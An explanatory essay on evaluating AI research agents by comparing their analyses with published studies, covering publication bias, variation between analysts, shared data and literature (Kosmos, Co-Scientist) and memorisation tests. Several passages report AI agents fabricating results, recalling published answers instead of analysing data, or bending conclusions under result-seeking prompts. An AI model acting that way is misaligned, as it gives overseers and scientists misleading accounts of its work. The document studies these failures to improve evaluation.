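Journals prefer significant results, which inflates the effects they publish. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.20, and many teams test it with 50 people in each of two groups. The standard error is then about 0.20, so an estimate has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. Around 17% of the teams will get an estimate that large, and those estimates will average about 0.50. If journals publish only those, the average published effect will be about two and a half times the true size, even if no team made a mistake.

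An agent that correctly analyses one of the published datasets will find the same inflated effect, because the inflation comes from chance variation in the data. If it correctly analyses a large new sample instead, it will find an effect of about 0.20, which disagrees with every published estimate.

Tyner and colleagues found a large drop of this kind. They tested 274 positive claims, with a median 99.6% chance (power) of detecting an effect as large as the original. Counting each paper once, 40.4% showed no significant effect and 9.7% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to d falling from about 0.52 to 0.20, a drop more than six times a tolerance of 0.05.

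About half of papers replicate, so one might set r at 0.5 for a test on new data. Even a perfect analyst would then match the published yes-or-no verdict only half the time, as often as a coin toss would.

But the replication rate is only a rough guide to r. Tyner and colleagues stress that one failed replication does not show that the original was wrong, because the new study can miss a real effect or differ in some unnoticed way. They also chose only positive results, so some decline was to be expected. And a successful replication can repeat a flaw in the original design.

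Selection can also happen inside a study, if researchers try several analyses and report the most favourable. This would cause mismatches even when a reanalysis uses the original data. Aczel and colleagues found a mean effect of 0.73 in the original reports and 0.49 in the reanalyses (the medians were 0.43 and 0.35). The original authors may have favoured large effects, or the reanalysts small ones, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

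### Several defensible answers

Some disagreements arise without any mistake or selection. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Two of these teams picked at random have only a 56% chance of agreeing.

Observational studies leave more room for disagreement than experimental ones. Aczel and colleagues found that every reanalyst supported the original claim in 47% of experimental studies but in only 27% of observational ones. An AI test built on observational studies will therefore tend to contain more mismatches that don't come from an error in either the AI's analysis or the published one.

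How closely researchers agree also depends on the stage of the analysis. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports on 146 teams that estimated the same causal effect. Their central estimates broadly agreed, but the variation between teams was often about as large as the uncertainty from sampling. Giving the teams a shared research design reduced agreement, partly because some did not follow it properly. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how the teams could clean and prepare the data.

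AI analysts disagree too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. One was the red-card data, and another came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers. The third was a long series of American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Four language models analysed each dataset under five prompts, for a total of 4,946 runs. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to hunt for a favourable result.

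A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of every run, including the code and intermediate outputs. It scored 13 aspects of the method and gave an overall verdict. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%, and rejected runs for inventing results, estimating the wrong quantity or leaving out any measure of uncertainty. Bertran and colleagues added the auditor because some agents in pilot runs made up their results, and others recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data.

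Even among approved runs, estimates on the election surveys ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many control variables to include and whether to pool survey years. Changing the prompt from the most sceptical to the most confirmation-seeking also raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming trial. The full spread of results is therefore probably wider than neutral analysts would produce.

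The audit may also have been uneven. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of its own runs, compared with 26–48% of the other models' runs. Its runs may have been better, or it may have judged them more leniently.

### A distribution as the yardstick

When competent analysts disagree this much, comparing an agent with the whole distribution of defensible results is often fairer than comparing it with one published number. Suppose a paper reports d = 0.40, and nine other competent analysts of the same data get 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.42 (invented figures). An agent that finds 0.26 misses the published result by 0.14, even though its estimate is the median of the nine. If it finds 0.40 instead, it matches the paper, but its estimate is higher than eight of the nine.

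The range of estimates is unreliable if it comes from only a few analysts. If the agent is as competent as the analysts and works independently, the chance that its estimate falls outside the range of n analysts' estimates is 2/(n + 1). With five analysts, the number Aczel and colleagues had for most datasets, such an agent would fall outside the range a third of the time. It takes 39 analysts to reduce this to 5%.

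Few people can recruit 39 analysts for every dataset. Bertran and colleagues point out that AI analysts can supply a distribution of results cheaply, and neutral prompts would help avoid deliberate searching for a particular result. But copies of one model may tend to make the same choices, so their results could span too narrow a range or centre on the wrong value. In the test by Holtdirk and colleagues, for example, the model's estimates correlated only weakly with those of human reanalysts. Using several models and at least a few people would be safer.

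A very wide distribution is not much use for scoring. If defensible estimates run from negative to positive, almost any answer passes, and scores on that dataset cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones. Likewise, when 20 competent teams say yes and nine say no, neither verdict should count as an error.

### Using papers that people have already verified

Another remedy is to test agents only on papers that people have checked. Kohler and colleagues used all 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. The institute's reviewers examine the replication package, run the code step by step and discuss problems with the original authors. After this check, a mismatch is much less likely to come from broken code or a misreported number.

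Using only papers that pass a reproduction check probably makes the test easier. Papers tend to pass when their data are open and their files are complete, which also makes them easier for an agent. The workflow in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reproduced 87% of 92 studies from their own materials, and its failures came from incomplete materials. Screening out papers with incomplete materials removes many of the cases in which an agent would struggle. Kohler and colleagues restored some of the difficulty by withholding the original code, which averaged 5,324 lines per package, so that the agents had to write their own.

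Verified papers are also unusual. Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers and found that about 77 (13%) reproduced precisely. The team had no data to test most of the others, and some fields were affected far more than others. According to the accepted manuscript, data were available for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education. The 48 papers used by Kohler and colleagues come from economics and political science journals, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent can analyse a psychology experiment or hospital records.

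This kind of verification can also miss faults in the reference, because it mainly establishes that the code and data produce the published number. A result that depends on a lucky sample will pass, and so may a coding error that the reviewers overlook.

### What to do with a mismatch

When an agent and a paper disagree, the first step is to rerun both analyses. Rerunning the original code on the original data shows whether it still gives the published number. If it doesn't, the reference is in doubt regardless of what the agent found. Running the agent several times shows how much its answers vary, and if they vary widely, its result is too unstable to count against the paper.

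The next step is to compare the two analyses stage by stage and find the first point at which they differ. The table shows this comparison for the invented neonatal example, in which the study found that a new policy cut the use of a treatment by 20 points and the agent found a cut of 13.

| Stage | Published study | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records loaded | 400 | 400 |
| Records kept | 384 | 354 |
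| Treated before the policy | 119 of 192 (62%) | 89 of 162 (55%) |
| Treated after the policy | 81 of 192 (42%) | 81 of 192 (42%) |
| Cut | 20 points | 13 points |

The analyses first differ in which records they keep. The agent dropped 30 records that had no birth weight, all for newborns treated before the policy changed. Putting them back gives the published 20 points, so this one choice explains the whole gap. If it had explained only part, the next step would be to look for a second difference later in the analysis.

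Kohler and colleagues automated this step. For every number that was more than 2% off, an AI agent compared the original code with the new code, and an AI auditor sorted the discrepancies into four types. Two were human errors (missing data and papers that misdescribed their own code), and two were agent errors (faulty summaries of the method and failures to follow the summary). None of the types covers a mistake in the original code. Leaving that out is reasonable for papers that people have verified, but for other papers it would wrongly treat the original code as the standard.

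Once the first difference is known, a third party should judge which choice was right. The judge should see the two choices labelled A and B, without the results and without knowing which came from the paper, because a judge who knows may side with the published version. Both choices should be described in plain words rather than code. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, the programming language would have revealed the source, since the agents wrote Python, while over half of the original packages were mainly in Stata and none were in Python.

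In the neonatal example, the judge would need to know why the birth weights are missing. If staff treated those newborns at once and never weighed them, the agent is wrong to drop them, because that removes treated babies from only one side of the comparison. If the 30 records are duplicates that the original authors failed to remove, the paper is wrong.

The judge should also receive some pairs whose results matched, because two errors can cancel out and produce a match. Reviewing only the mismatches can raise an agent's score but never lower it.

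An AI judge would be cheaper than an expert. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that the best model detected 99% of the errors in their single-error test, while the first reasoning models had found only around 30% about eighteen months earlier. But a high detection rate does not rule out false alarms like those in the astrophysics case, so an expert should still confirm any error the AI judge flags.

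The last step is to record the verdict and adjust the comparison:

| Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent was wrong | Count the mismatch as a failure |
| The paper was wrong | Correct the reference and rescore every agent, including those that had matched it |
| Both were wrong | Count a failure and correct the reference |
| Neither was wrong | Compare the agent with a distribution, or leave the claim out of the score |
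| The materials do not settle it | Report the case separately |

Anyone who publishes a match rate should also give the number of cases in each row. If an agent matches 70 of 100 papers and half of the mismatches are due to mistakes in the papers, the agent made 15 errors among the mismatches, not 30.

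## Finding data and sources that both analyses share

Two analyses can match because they contain the same mistake, which happens most easily when they used the same data, code or literature. Such a mistake can go unnoticed because people usually accept a match and investigate only when results differ.

Two analyses have statistically independent errors if knowing that one is wrong does not change the chance that the other is wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of the two separate chances. Suppose two analysts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The table shows how strongly their agreement supports their answer when none, half or all of their errors come from a fault that affects both.

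| Cause of the errors | Chance that the analysts agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 68% | 6% |
| Half shared | 82% | 14% |
| Entirely shared | 100% | 20% |

As the analysts share more of their errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In the bottom row, an agreed answer is as likely to be wrong as a single analyst's answer.

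The invented neonatal study shows three kinds of error that a dataset can pass on to both analyses. The newborns treated after the policy changed may have been unusually healthy by chance (sampling error). Staff may have recorded treatments less carefully after the change (measurement error). Or the hospital may have hired more experienced doctors in the same month, so that the effect of their work is attributed to the policy (confounding). In all three cases, an agent that reanalyses the records will find the same misleading reduction as the original study. Their agreement helps to rule out mistakes that the two analysts would have made separately, such as a bug in the code, but not errors that come from the shared data.

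Two analyses can have more than their data in common:

| Shared item | What both analyses can inherit |
|---|---|
| Records | An unusual sample, a faulty instrument, or a difference between groups that nobody recorded |
| Cleaned variables | A wrong exclusion or a miscoded category from before either analysis began |
| Code | A bug |
| Software defaults | An unsuitable setting that neither analyst chose, such as dropping every row with a missing value |
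| Cited papers | A false or outdated finding |
| Wording of the question | An assumption that rules out the right answer |

One of the Kosmos studies combined several of these. Mitchener and colleagues gave the agent the same public genetic data that a human team had used to look for proteins that affect scarring of the heart, and told it which three software packages to use. Each analysis found 32 significant proteins, 31 of them the same, and the estimated effects of those 31 had a correlation of 0.9991. Mitchener and colleagues write that the two analyses "independently identified" the same leading protein. This is fair in the everyday sense, since neither copied the other, but their errors were far from statistically independent.

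But sharing data doesn't guarantee a close numerical match. In another study, Kosmos received preprocessed data on the wiring of nerve cells in five species and had to fit a statistical distribution to them, which leaves much more room for disagreement than taking a simple average. Its fitted averages correlated with the published ones at 0.77 for the number of synapses and only 0.46 for the number of connected cells, even after the researchers had left out some impossible values. The researchers blame known problems in the fitting package that Kosmos chose.

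### The mouse-brain measurements

The mouse-brain study, Kosmos's first reported discovery, relied largely on averages. The shared measurements came from six cooled mice, six controls, and five mice that had received the same brain stimulation but were kept warm. For each metabolite, both analyses used the base-10 logarithm of the fold change, which is the ratio of the metabolite's level in the cooled mice to its level in the controls, so a doubling is about 0.301.

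Here are invented readings for one metabolite:

| Group | Readings from six mice | Average reading | Average of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80, 90, 100, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 1.996 |
| Cooled | 150, 180, 200, 210, 220, 240 | 200 | 2.296 |

One analyst might divide the average readings and then take the logarithm, which gives 0.301. Another might take the logarithms first and subtract their averages, which gives 0.300. Their results differ by only about 0.001. If someone repeated the whole experiment with new mice that varied as much as these, the results of the two experiments would typically differ by about 0.05, roughly fifty times as much.

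Now suppose the instrument had read every cooled sample 20% too high. Both analysts' results would rise by 0.079, and the gap between them would stay the same. The R² of 0.998 between Kosmos's fold changes and the original ones is therefore what one would expect from two competent calculations, whether or not the measurements were any good. R² can even miss some mistakes in the calculation. It would have been just as high if Kosmos had swapped the cooled and control groups and so reversed every change. (It hadn't, since the directions agreed as well.)

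The overlap of nine metabolites in the top fifteen is more informative. If there were 150 metabolites to choose from (an invented number), two random lists of fifteen would share between one and two on average. But any sensible ranking of the same measurements will pick out many of the same metabolites, so a short script that ranks them by fold change or p-value is a fairer baseline than random lists. If the script's list also shares nine metabolites with the original, the overlap is no evidence that Kosmos has any skill beyond the script's.

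Kosmos also had to make choices to identify the pathway. It tested which biological pathways had more altered metabolites than chance would explain, and nucleotide metabolism ranked first. The result of such a test depends on the cut-off for calling a metabolite altered and on the database that assigns metabolites to pathways. The original researchers had also reported changes related to phospholipids and sphingolipids, two families of fats, so Kosmos could have emphasised something else. But the file may have made the choice easier, because it contained polar metabolites, a class that includes nucleotides but few whole fat molecules.

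The interpretation is probably the most informative part of the match. Kosmos inferred recycling because the building blocks of nucleotides had mostly fallen while the finished nucleotides had risen. It also considered whether the brain was making nucleotides from scratch, but rejected this because the finished nucleotides did not correlate strongly with their raw materials.

Even here, the two analyses shared a research objective and a data file. The objective was to find the metabolic adaptations that enable cooling to protect the brain, which assumes that such adaptations exist. Neither analysis looked for protection from any other source. The data also show how much of each metabolite was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making or using it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the rejection of new synthesis uncertain. It also weakens the shared conclusion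 about recycling, because a nucleotide can build up when the brain uses it more slowly. Following labelled molecules through the pathway would test the explanation in a way that a third analysis of the same file could not.

Another Kosmos study partly made such a test by using different data. The agent found that certain neurons in ageing mice had lower activity in genes that help keep a cell's "eat me" signals hidden. In Edison Scientific's announcement of Kosmos, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) report a similar decrease in a separate dataset from people with Alzheimer's disease. A fault in the mouse measurements could not have caused the human result. The findings differ slightly, because the mouse data compared ages and the human data compared stages of disease, but their agreement is evidence about the biology as well as about whether the calculations were correct.

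### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

Shared literature can produce a match even when there is no dataset. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses and rank them. According to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, Co-Scientist took 48 hours to reach a conclusion that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing and had not yet published.

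The question was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Penadés studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which can make their own capsids but not tails. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, so it was unclear how nearly identical cf-PICIs had spread between species. The team found one cf-PICI in seven species.

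*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) explains how cf-PICIs spread between bacterial species. Their capsids leave the cell without tails and then join with spare tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, the researchers mixed tailless capsids from one species of bacteria with phage tails from another and checked which bacteria received the DNA. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes this hypothesis as matching the mechanism found in the laboratory.

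The system almost certainly had no access to the manuscript. Tiago Costa, who led the work with Penadés, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that the team kept the results secret while seeking a patent. But New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given the system their 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. The system therefore had one of the main pieces of the answer.

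Accounts of the rest of the input differ. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as "minimal background information" and say that the system reached the hypothesis independently. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the research question, the introduction and the list of references. The difference matters because the introduction that He and colleagues later published contains both the hypothesis and the main finding. The system presumably received an earlier or shortened version, since thinkmicrobe, in *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, notes that everything in the documented input was already public.

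The table separates what other researchers could have read beforehand from what was new.

| Part of the explanation | Public beforehand? | Proposed by Co-Scientist? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails to spread | Yes | Not needed |
| Tails largely determine which bacteria a phage can infect | Yes | Not needed |
| Phages probably make more tails than they use | Yes | Not needed |
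| cf-PICIs spread between species by using tails from different phages | Apparently not | Yes |
| Their capsids leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | No | No |

On the podcast, Penadés likewise says that everything the system needed was already there, and he describes its work as mostly "connecting the dots". His team had missed the connection because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell already has a tail. The system suggested that different tails might be involved, but not how or when the capsids would acquire them. The researchers asked a follow-up question about this, and Penadés thought the answer was very poor.

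Defenders of the result can reply that connecting published facts is itself an achievement. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Costa says AI could bring together all the available evidence and point researchers to the most important questions. Maria Liakata, a natural-language researcher, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI can create new knowledge by combining what already exists.

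There is good evidence that the connection was not obvious. Experts had known the underlying facts for years without seeing it. The researchers gave the same information to seven other AI systems, and thinkmicrobe reports that none of them proposed that the capsids interact with different tails. Since every system had the same sources, the sources alone cannot explain Co-Scientist's success. But the comparison doesn't show which feature of Co-Scientist made the difference. Co-Scientist ran for days and the others for minutes, so the extra computing may have mattered more than its design.

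The match is therefore decent evidence that Co-Scientist can draw a useful inference from the literature. It adds almost nothing to the evidence that the mechanism is real, because Co-Scientist made no new observations. The evidence for the mechanism comes from the experiments with capsids and tails.

A second test shows how relying on the literature can go wrong. The question was why plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria, rarely carry the sequences that would let phages transport them. Penadés's team had concluded, but not published, that moving too easily would harm the plasmids. Most of the literature treats plasmids as selfish elements that spread as much as they can, and The Cognitive Revolution quotes Penadés as saying that the system's hypotheses followed this view and were wrong. Judged by their agreement with published papers, the hypotheses would have looked good.

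Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist can repeat errors from the papers it uses, relies on open-access literature, and has access to few negative results.

### Counting shared evidence

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated studies are worth. If n studies are equally precise and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, then

Effective number of studies = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

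Ten studies with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent studies. The formula comes from survey sampling. In *Survey Sampling* (1965), Leslie Kish used the term "design effect" for the precision lost when people from the same cluster resemble each other.

The effective number of studies is the number of independent studies whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. It follows from the variance of an average. If each study's error has variance σ², the average of n independent studies has an error variance of σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the errors adds a term for every pair of studies, so the variance becomes σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

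| Correlation between errors | Ten studies count as | A hundred studies count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, any number of studies together count as at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent studies. Running more copies of an agent on one dataset soon stops helping for the same reason. Suppose the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and affects every run equally, while each run's own choices add an error of 0.05. The correlation between the runs' errors is then 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8. Averaging ten runs reduces the typical error from 0.112 to 0.101, and even a thousand runs could not bring it below 0.10. The thousands of runs by Bertran and colleagues are plenty for studying how analysts' choices differ, but their evidence about the world comes from only three datasets.

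ρ is hard to estimate because it is the correlation between errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the truth. It differs from the correlation between two sets of results, which can be high simply because both are right. When the overlap is hard to measure, one can calculate the effective number for a low and a high value of ρ and report both. When every analysis uses the same dataset, it is simpler to count them as one study for any question about sampling, measurement or confounding.

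For shared literature, one can count papers instead. Researchers who compare systematic reviews use the corrected covered area, which Pieper and colleagues introduced in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview* (2014):

Corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of distinct studies they cover, and N is the total number of inclusions, counting a study once for each review that includes it. Suppose three reviews cover 20 distinct studies. Ten appear in one review, four in two reviews and six in all three, which makes 10 + 8 + 18 = 36 inclusions. The corrected covered area is (36 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 40%. It would be 0% if no study appeared in more than one review and 100% if every review included every study. Pieper and colleagues classify anything above 15% as very high overlap.

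The same calculation can compare an agent's sources with a published paper's references. If the agent used 30 papers and the published paper cites 40, with 14 in common, there are 56 distinct papers and 70 inclusions. The corrected covered area is 14/56, or 25%. With only two lists, it always equals the number of shared papers divided by the number of distinct papers.

An overlap can be important even when the percentage of shared papers is low, because the measure gives every paper the same weight. If Co-Scientist had read a thousand papers and shared only the 2023 one with Penadés's team, the percentage would have been tiny, but that paper contained much of the answer. Two papers can also report on the same patients, so it is better to count underlying studies than publications.

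### A checklist for tracing provenance

These checks are much easier if someone saves the agent's inputs and logs from the start.

1. List every file that each analysis used, with its version and number of records. Identical checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) prove that two files are the same, but different checksums do not prove that the data are different, since changing one column name changes the checksum.

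2. Trace the records back to where, when and from whom someone collected them. Two databases with different names may contain the same patients, so compare sites, dates and sample sizes, and participant codes if they are available.

3. Find out who cleaned the data. If the agent received a cleaned file, rerun the analysis from the raw records, or at least check the exclusions and the definitions of the main variables.

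4. Compare the code, software packages, default settings and reference databases. Then change the shared ones where a reasonable alternative exists and see whether the match survives.

5. Keep the complete prompt and every attachment. Compare them with the reference study and with earlier papers by the same team, and mark any sentence that contains part of the answer.

6. List everything the agent opened while working, including papers that it did not cite. Rodriques and Hinks say that users can trace each conclusion in a Kosmos report to lines of code or passages in the literature. Gottweis and colleagues list the tracing of claims to specific figures or data as future work for Co-Scientist.

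7. Follow each important claim to its original evidence. Five papers that all cite one experiment count as one source.

8. Remove the most important shared source and run the agent again. For Co-Scientist, this would mean withholding the 2023 paper and blocking it from searches. If the hypothesis disappears over several runs, the match probably depended on that paper. If it remains, the model may still have learned the paper's contents in training.

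9. Beside each match, write down which errors the two analyses could have in common. If sampling, measurement or confounding is on the list, only new data can test for it.

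## Testing whether the model already knew the answer

If a paper was in a model's training data, the model may remember the result even when the agent is not given the paper. This contamination can let the agent match the result without analysing the study's data properly, or at all.

In the simplest case, recall, the model can give the published result from memory. With partial familiarity, it cannot state the result but has retained details that point towards it, such as which variables or methods worked. Informed guessing requires no memory of the study, only general knowledge that makes the result easy to predict. The table shows how each could produce a match in the invented neonatal example. In that example, the study found a cut of 20 points, and the agent found a cut of 13 after dropping newborns with no recorded birth weight.

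| Prior knowledge | What the model knows | How it leads to a match |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The policy cut the treatment by 20 points | The agent reports 20 points, or changes its code until it gets that figure |
| Partial familiarity | The study kept newborns with no recorded birth weight | The agent keeps them too, and its code gives 20 points |
| Informed guessing | Hospitals often change a policy to reduce a treatment, and its use then falls | The agent reports a cut whatever its code shows |

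In the likelihood-ratio formula, recall raises m (the chance of repeating a known answer) and informed guessing raises g (the chance of matching by a guess). Recall most weakens the evidence from numerical matches. Guessing mainly affects verdicts, because general knowledge rarely supplies an exact number.

Partial familiarity is harder to place in the formula, because the agent writes real code and computes a real result but makes a key choice from memory. On a new dataset with no paper to remember, it would have to make that choice using its own judgement, and agreement with the published result did not test that judgement.

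### How much a model can guess about a health survey

Patel, Manrai and colleagues, in *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, measured what a model can predict without seeing the data. They used NHANES, a large American health survey, to compute 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and measures of health. They then picked 1,500 of these correlations, of which a third were significant after a strict correction for the number of tests (Bonferroni), a third only after a more lenient one, and a third after neither. They asked an OpenAI model from 2024 to predict the direction, size and p-value of each correlation and grade the strength of the evidence.

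The table includes Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Pairs | Same direction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 that the model graded as high evidence | 73% | 0.49 |
| Significant after the strict correction | 65% | 0.25 |
| Significant only after the lenient correction | 43% | 0.09 |
| Borderline (apparently the pairs significant after neither) | 12% | About 0 |

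The kappa of about zero means that the 12% is about what chance would produce. Chance agreement may be this far below the 50% of a coin toss because the model often predicted no clear direction. The model also predicted the sizes of the correlations poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.21 between predicted and observed values.

Published findings probably resemble the pairs that passed the strict correction more than the rest, since journals favour strong results. Those pairs made up only 5% of the roughly 119,000 NHANES associations catalogued in *The architecture of exposome-phenome associations*. A model that guesses will therefore tend to look better against published studies than against associations picked at random.

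If g is 0.65, the model recalls nothing, and a sound analyst matches the published direction 74% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, then a match in direction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Researchers have published many papers on NHANES, so the model may have recalled some of its correct answers. Those answers still belong in the baseline, which should include everything the model can answer without the data. Recall would matter, though, to someone who wanted to know how the model would do on an unfamiliar survey.

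Asking the model for references does not establish where a prediction came from. Patel and colleagues could not verify 41% of the references it gave.

### An agent that knew one of the published answers

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* how easily recall can go unnoticed. They built an agent to explain how parts of language models work. Researchers in this field look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. Most of the components are attention heads, which move information from one word of a text to another.

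The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The published analysis sorts 18 heads into six groups by function. One group, the "name movers", copies the right name to the end of the sentence.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received a circuit's components and 20 example prompts, but wasn't told what the components do. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its explanation. It could check which words a head attended to, see which next words the head's output favoured, or replace that output with the head's output on a different sentence. It used these tools about 14 times per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged which published description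 each explanation matched.

Across six published analyses, the agent looked competitive with the human experts, though its scores were usually not perfect. But a much simpler system did about as well by giving Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asking for an explanation in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent because it designed new prompts to test its hypotheses, which the simpler system could not do. Scoring only the final explanation gives no credit for that. The extra experiments may also have added little, or Claude may have needed little evidence to produce the expected answers.

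The researchers then asked Claude, without tools or web access, what it knew about the GPT-2 circuit. Claude listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. It had not mentioned this knowledge during the task, and most of its explanations had avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although the one-shot system called one head a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly. Someone who read only the explanations and scores could easily have concluded that Claude did not know the circuit.

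GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. If the explanations name the head they describe, as an example in the appendix does, the judge could match layer 9, head 9 to the right description from memory, without considering the agent's evidence. Removing the head labels before judging would prevent this.

The published answers also had faults. One analysis of a different model, Pythia-160M, labels an attention head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word (or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

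In another circuit, which tracks the object in each box, the published analysis labels 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Across 500 examples, only 12 of those heads attended most strongly to that object more than half the time. An agent that repeated the published labels from memory could outscore one that examined the evidence carefully.

### Judging the groups by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that does not use the published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's behaviour. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately the weights that determine what it passes on. They measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed after each swap, and averaged the two figures to get the distance between the heads.

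Heads in a good group should be close to each other and far from other groups. The silhouette score expresses this. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, then

Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. The table gives averages over all heads for the five circuits the researchers tested, with the best run in brackets.

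| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

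Both systems beat random grouping on average, and on acronyms their best runs beat the published groups. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouettes tended to agree better with the published groups. On Pythia-160M, silhouette and agreement were almost unrelated.

The measure can show when the agent's grouping is better than the paper's, which agreement with the paper cannot. But it assesses only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but misdescribed what they do would still score well. It also doesn't detect recall, because a model that remembered the published groups would get the same score as those groups. Haklay and colleagues describe the measure as a proof of concept.

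### Asking for the answer without the data

The most direct test is to take away the data and still ask for the answer. *ReplicationBench* contains 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, each with a numerical answer. It removed the tools for running code and required each model to submit its best guess for every task. The table compares the models' scores from guessing with their normal scores and with their scores when the published values were left visible in the paper. The guessing scores are for models that could reason before answering.

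| Model | Normal score | Guessing without code | Published values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19% | 5.4% | 16% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 5.0% | 19% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 23% |

The developers call the guessing rate a memorisation rate and conclude that leakage is not a concern because the values are below 9%. But the normal scores were also low, and o3 and o4-mini reached more than half of theirs by guessing, while GPT-5 reached only a tenth. Subtracting the guessing rate from the normal score would not give the share due to real analysis, because the models may have guessed answers that they could also have computed.

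The rate includes lucky and informed guesses as well as recall, so it can overstate recall. It can also understate what the models have memorized, and the developers warn that it is not a strict upper bound on contamination. For example, a model that has memorized a paper's criteria for filtering stars cannot use them to calculate a number until it can run code.

A better design tests recall and guessing separately. Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, did this with much newer models on 52 tasks built from real laboratory records. In one session they asked the model to identify the task's source and say what it remembered about it. In another they asked for the most likely answer, and a third call graded both replies. Claude Opus 5.5 named 9 of the 52 sources, recalled none of their conclusions and worked out 2 answers without data. Claude Fable 5.2 named 16 sources and recalled 1 conclusion.

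Wan and Zhu also ran 33 of the tasks with two models, refusing every experiment, and neither model passed any task. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't already know the answers, because the scoring gives separate credit for reaching the answer from evidence gathered during the run. An agent without experiments cannot earn that credit even if it knows the answer.

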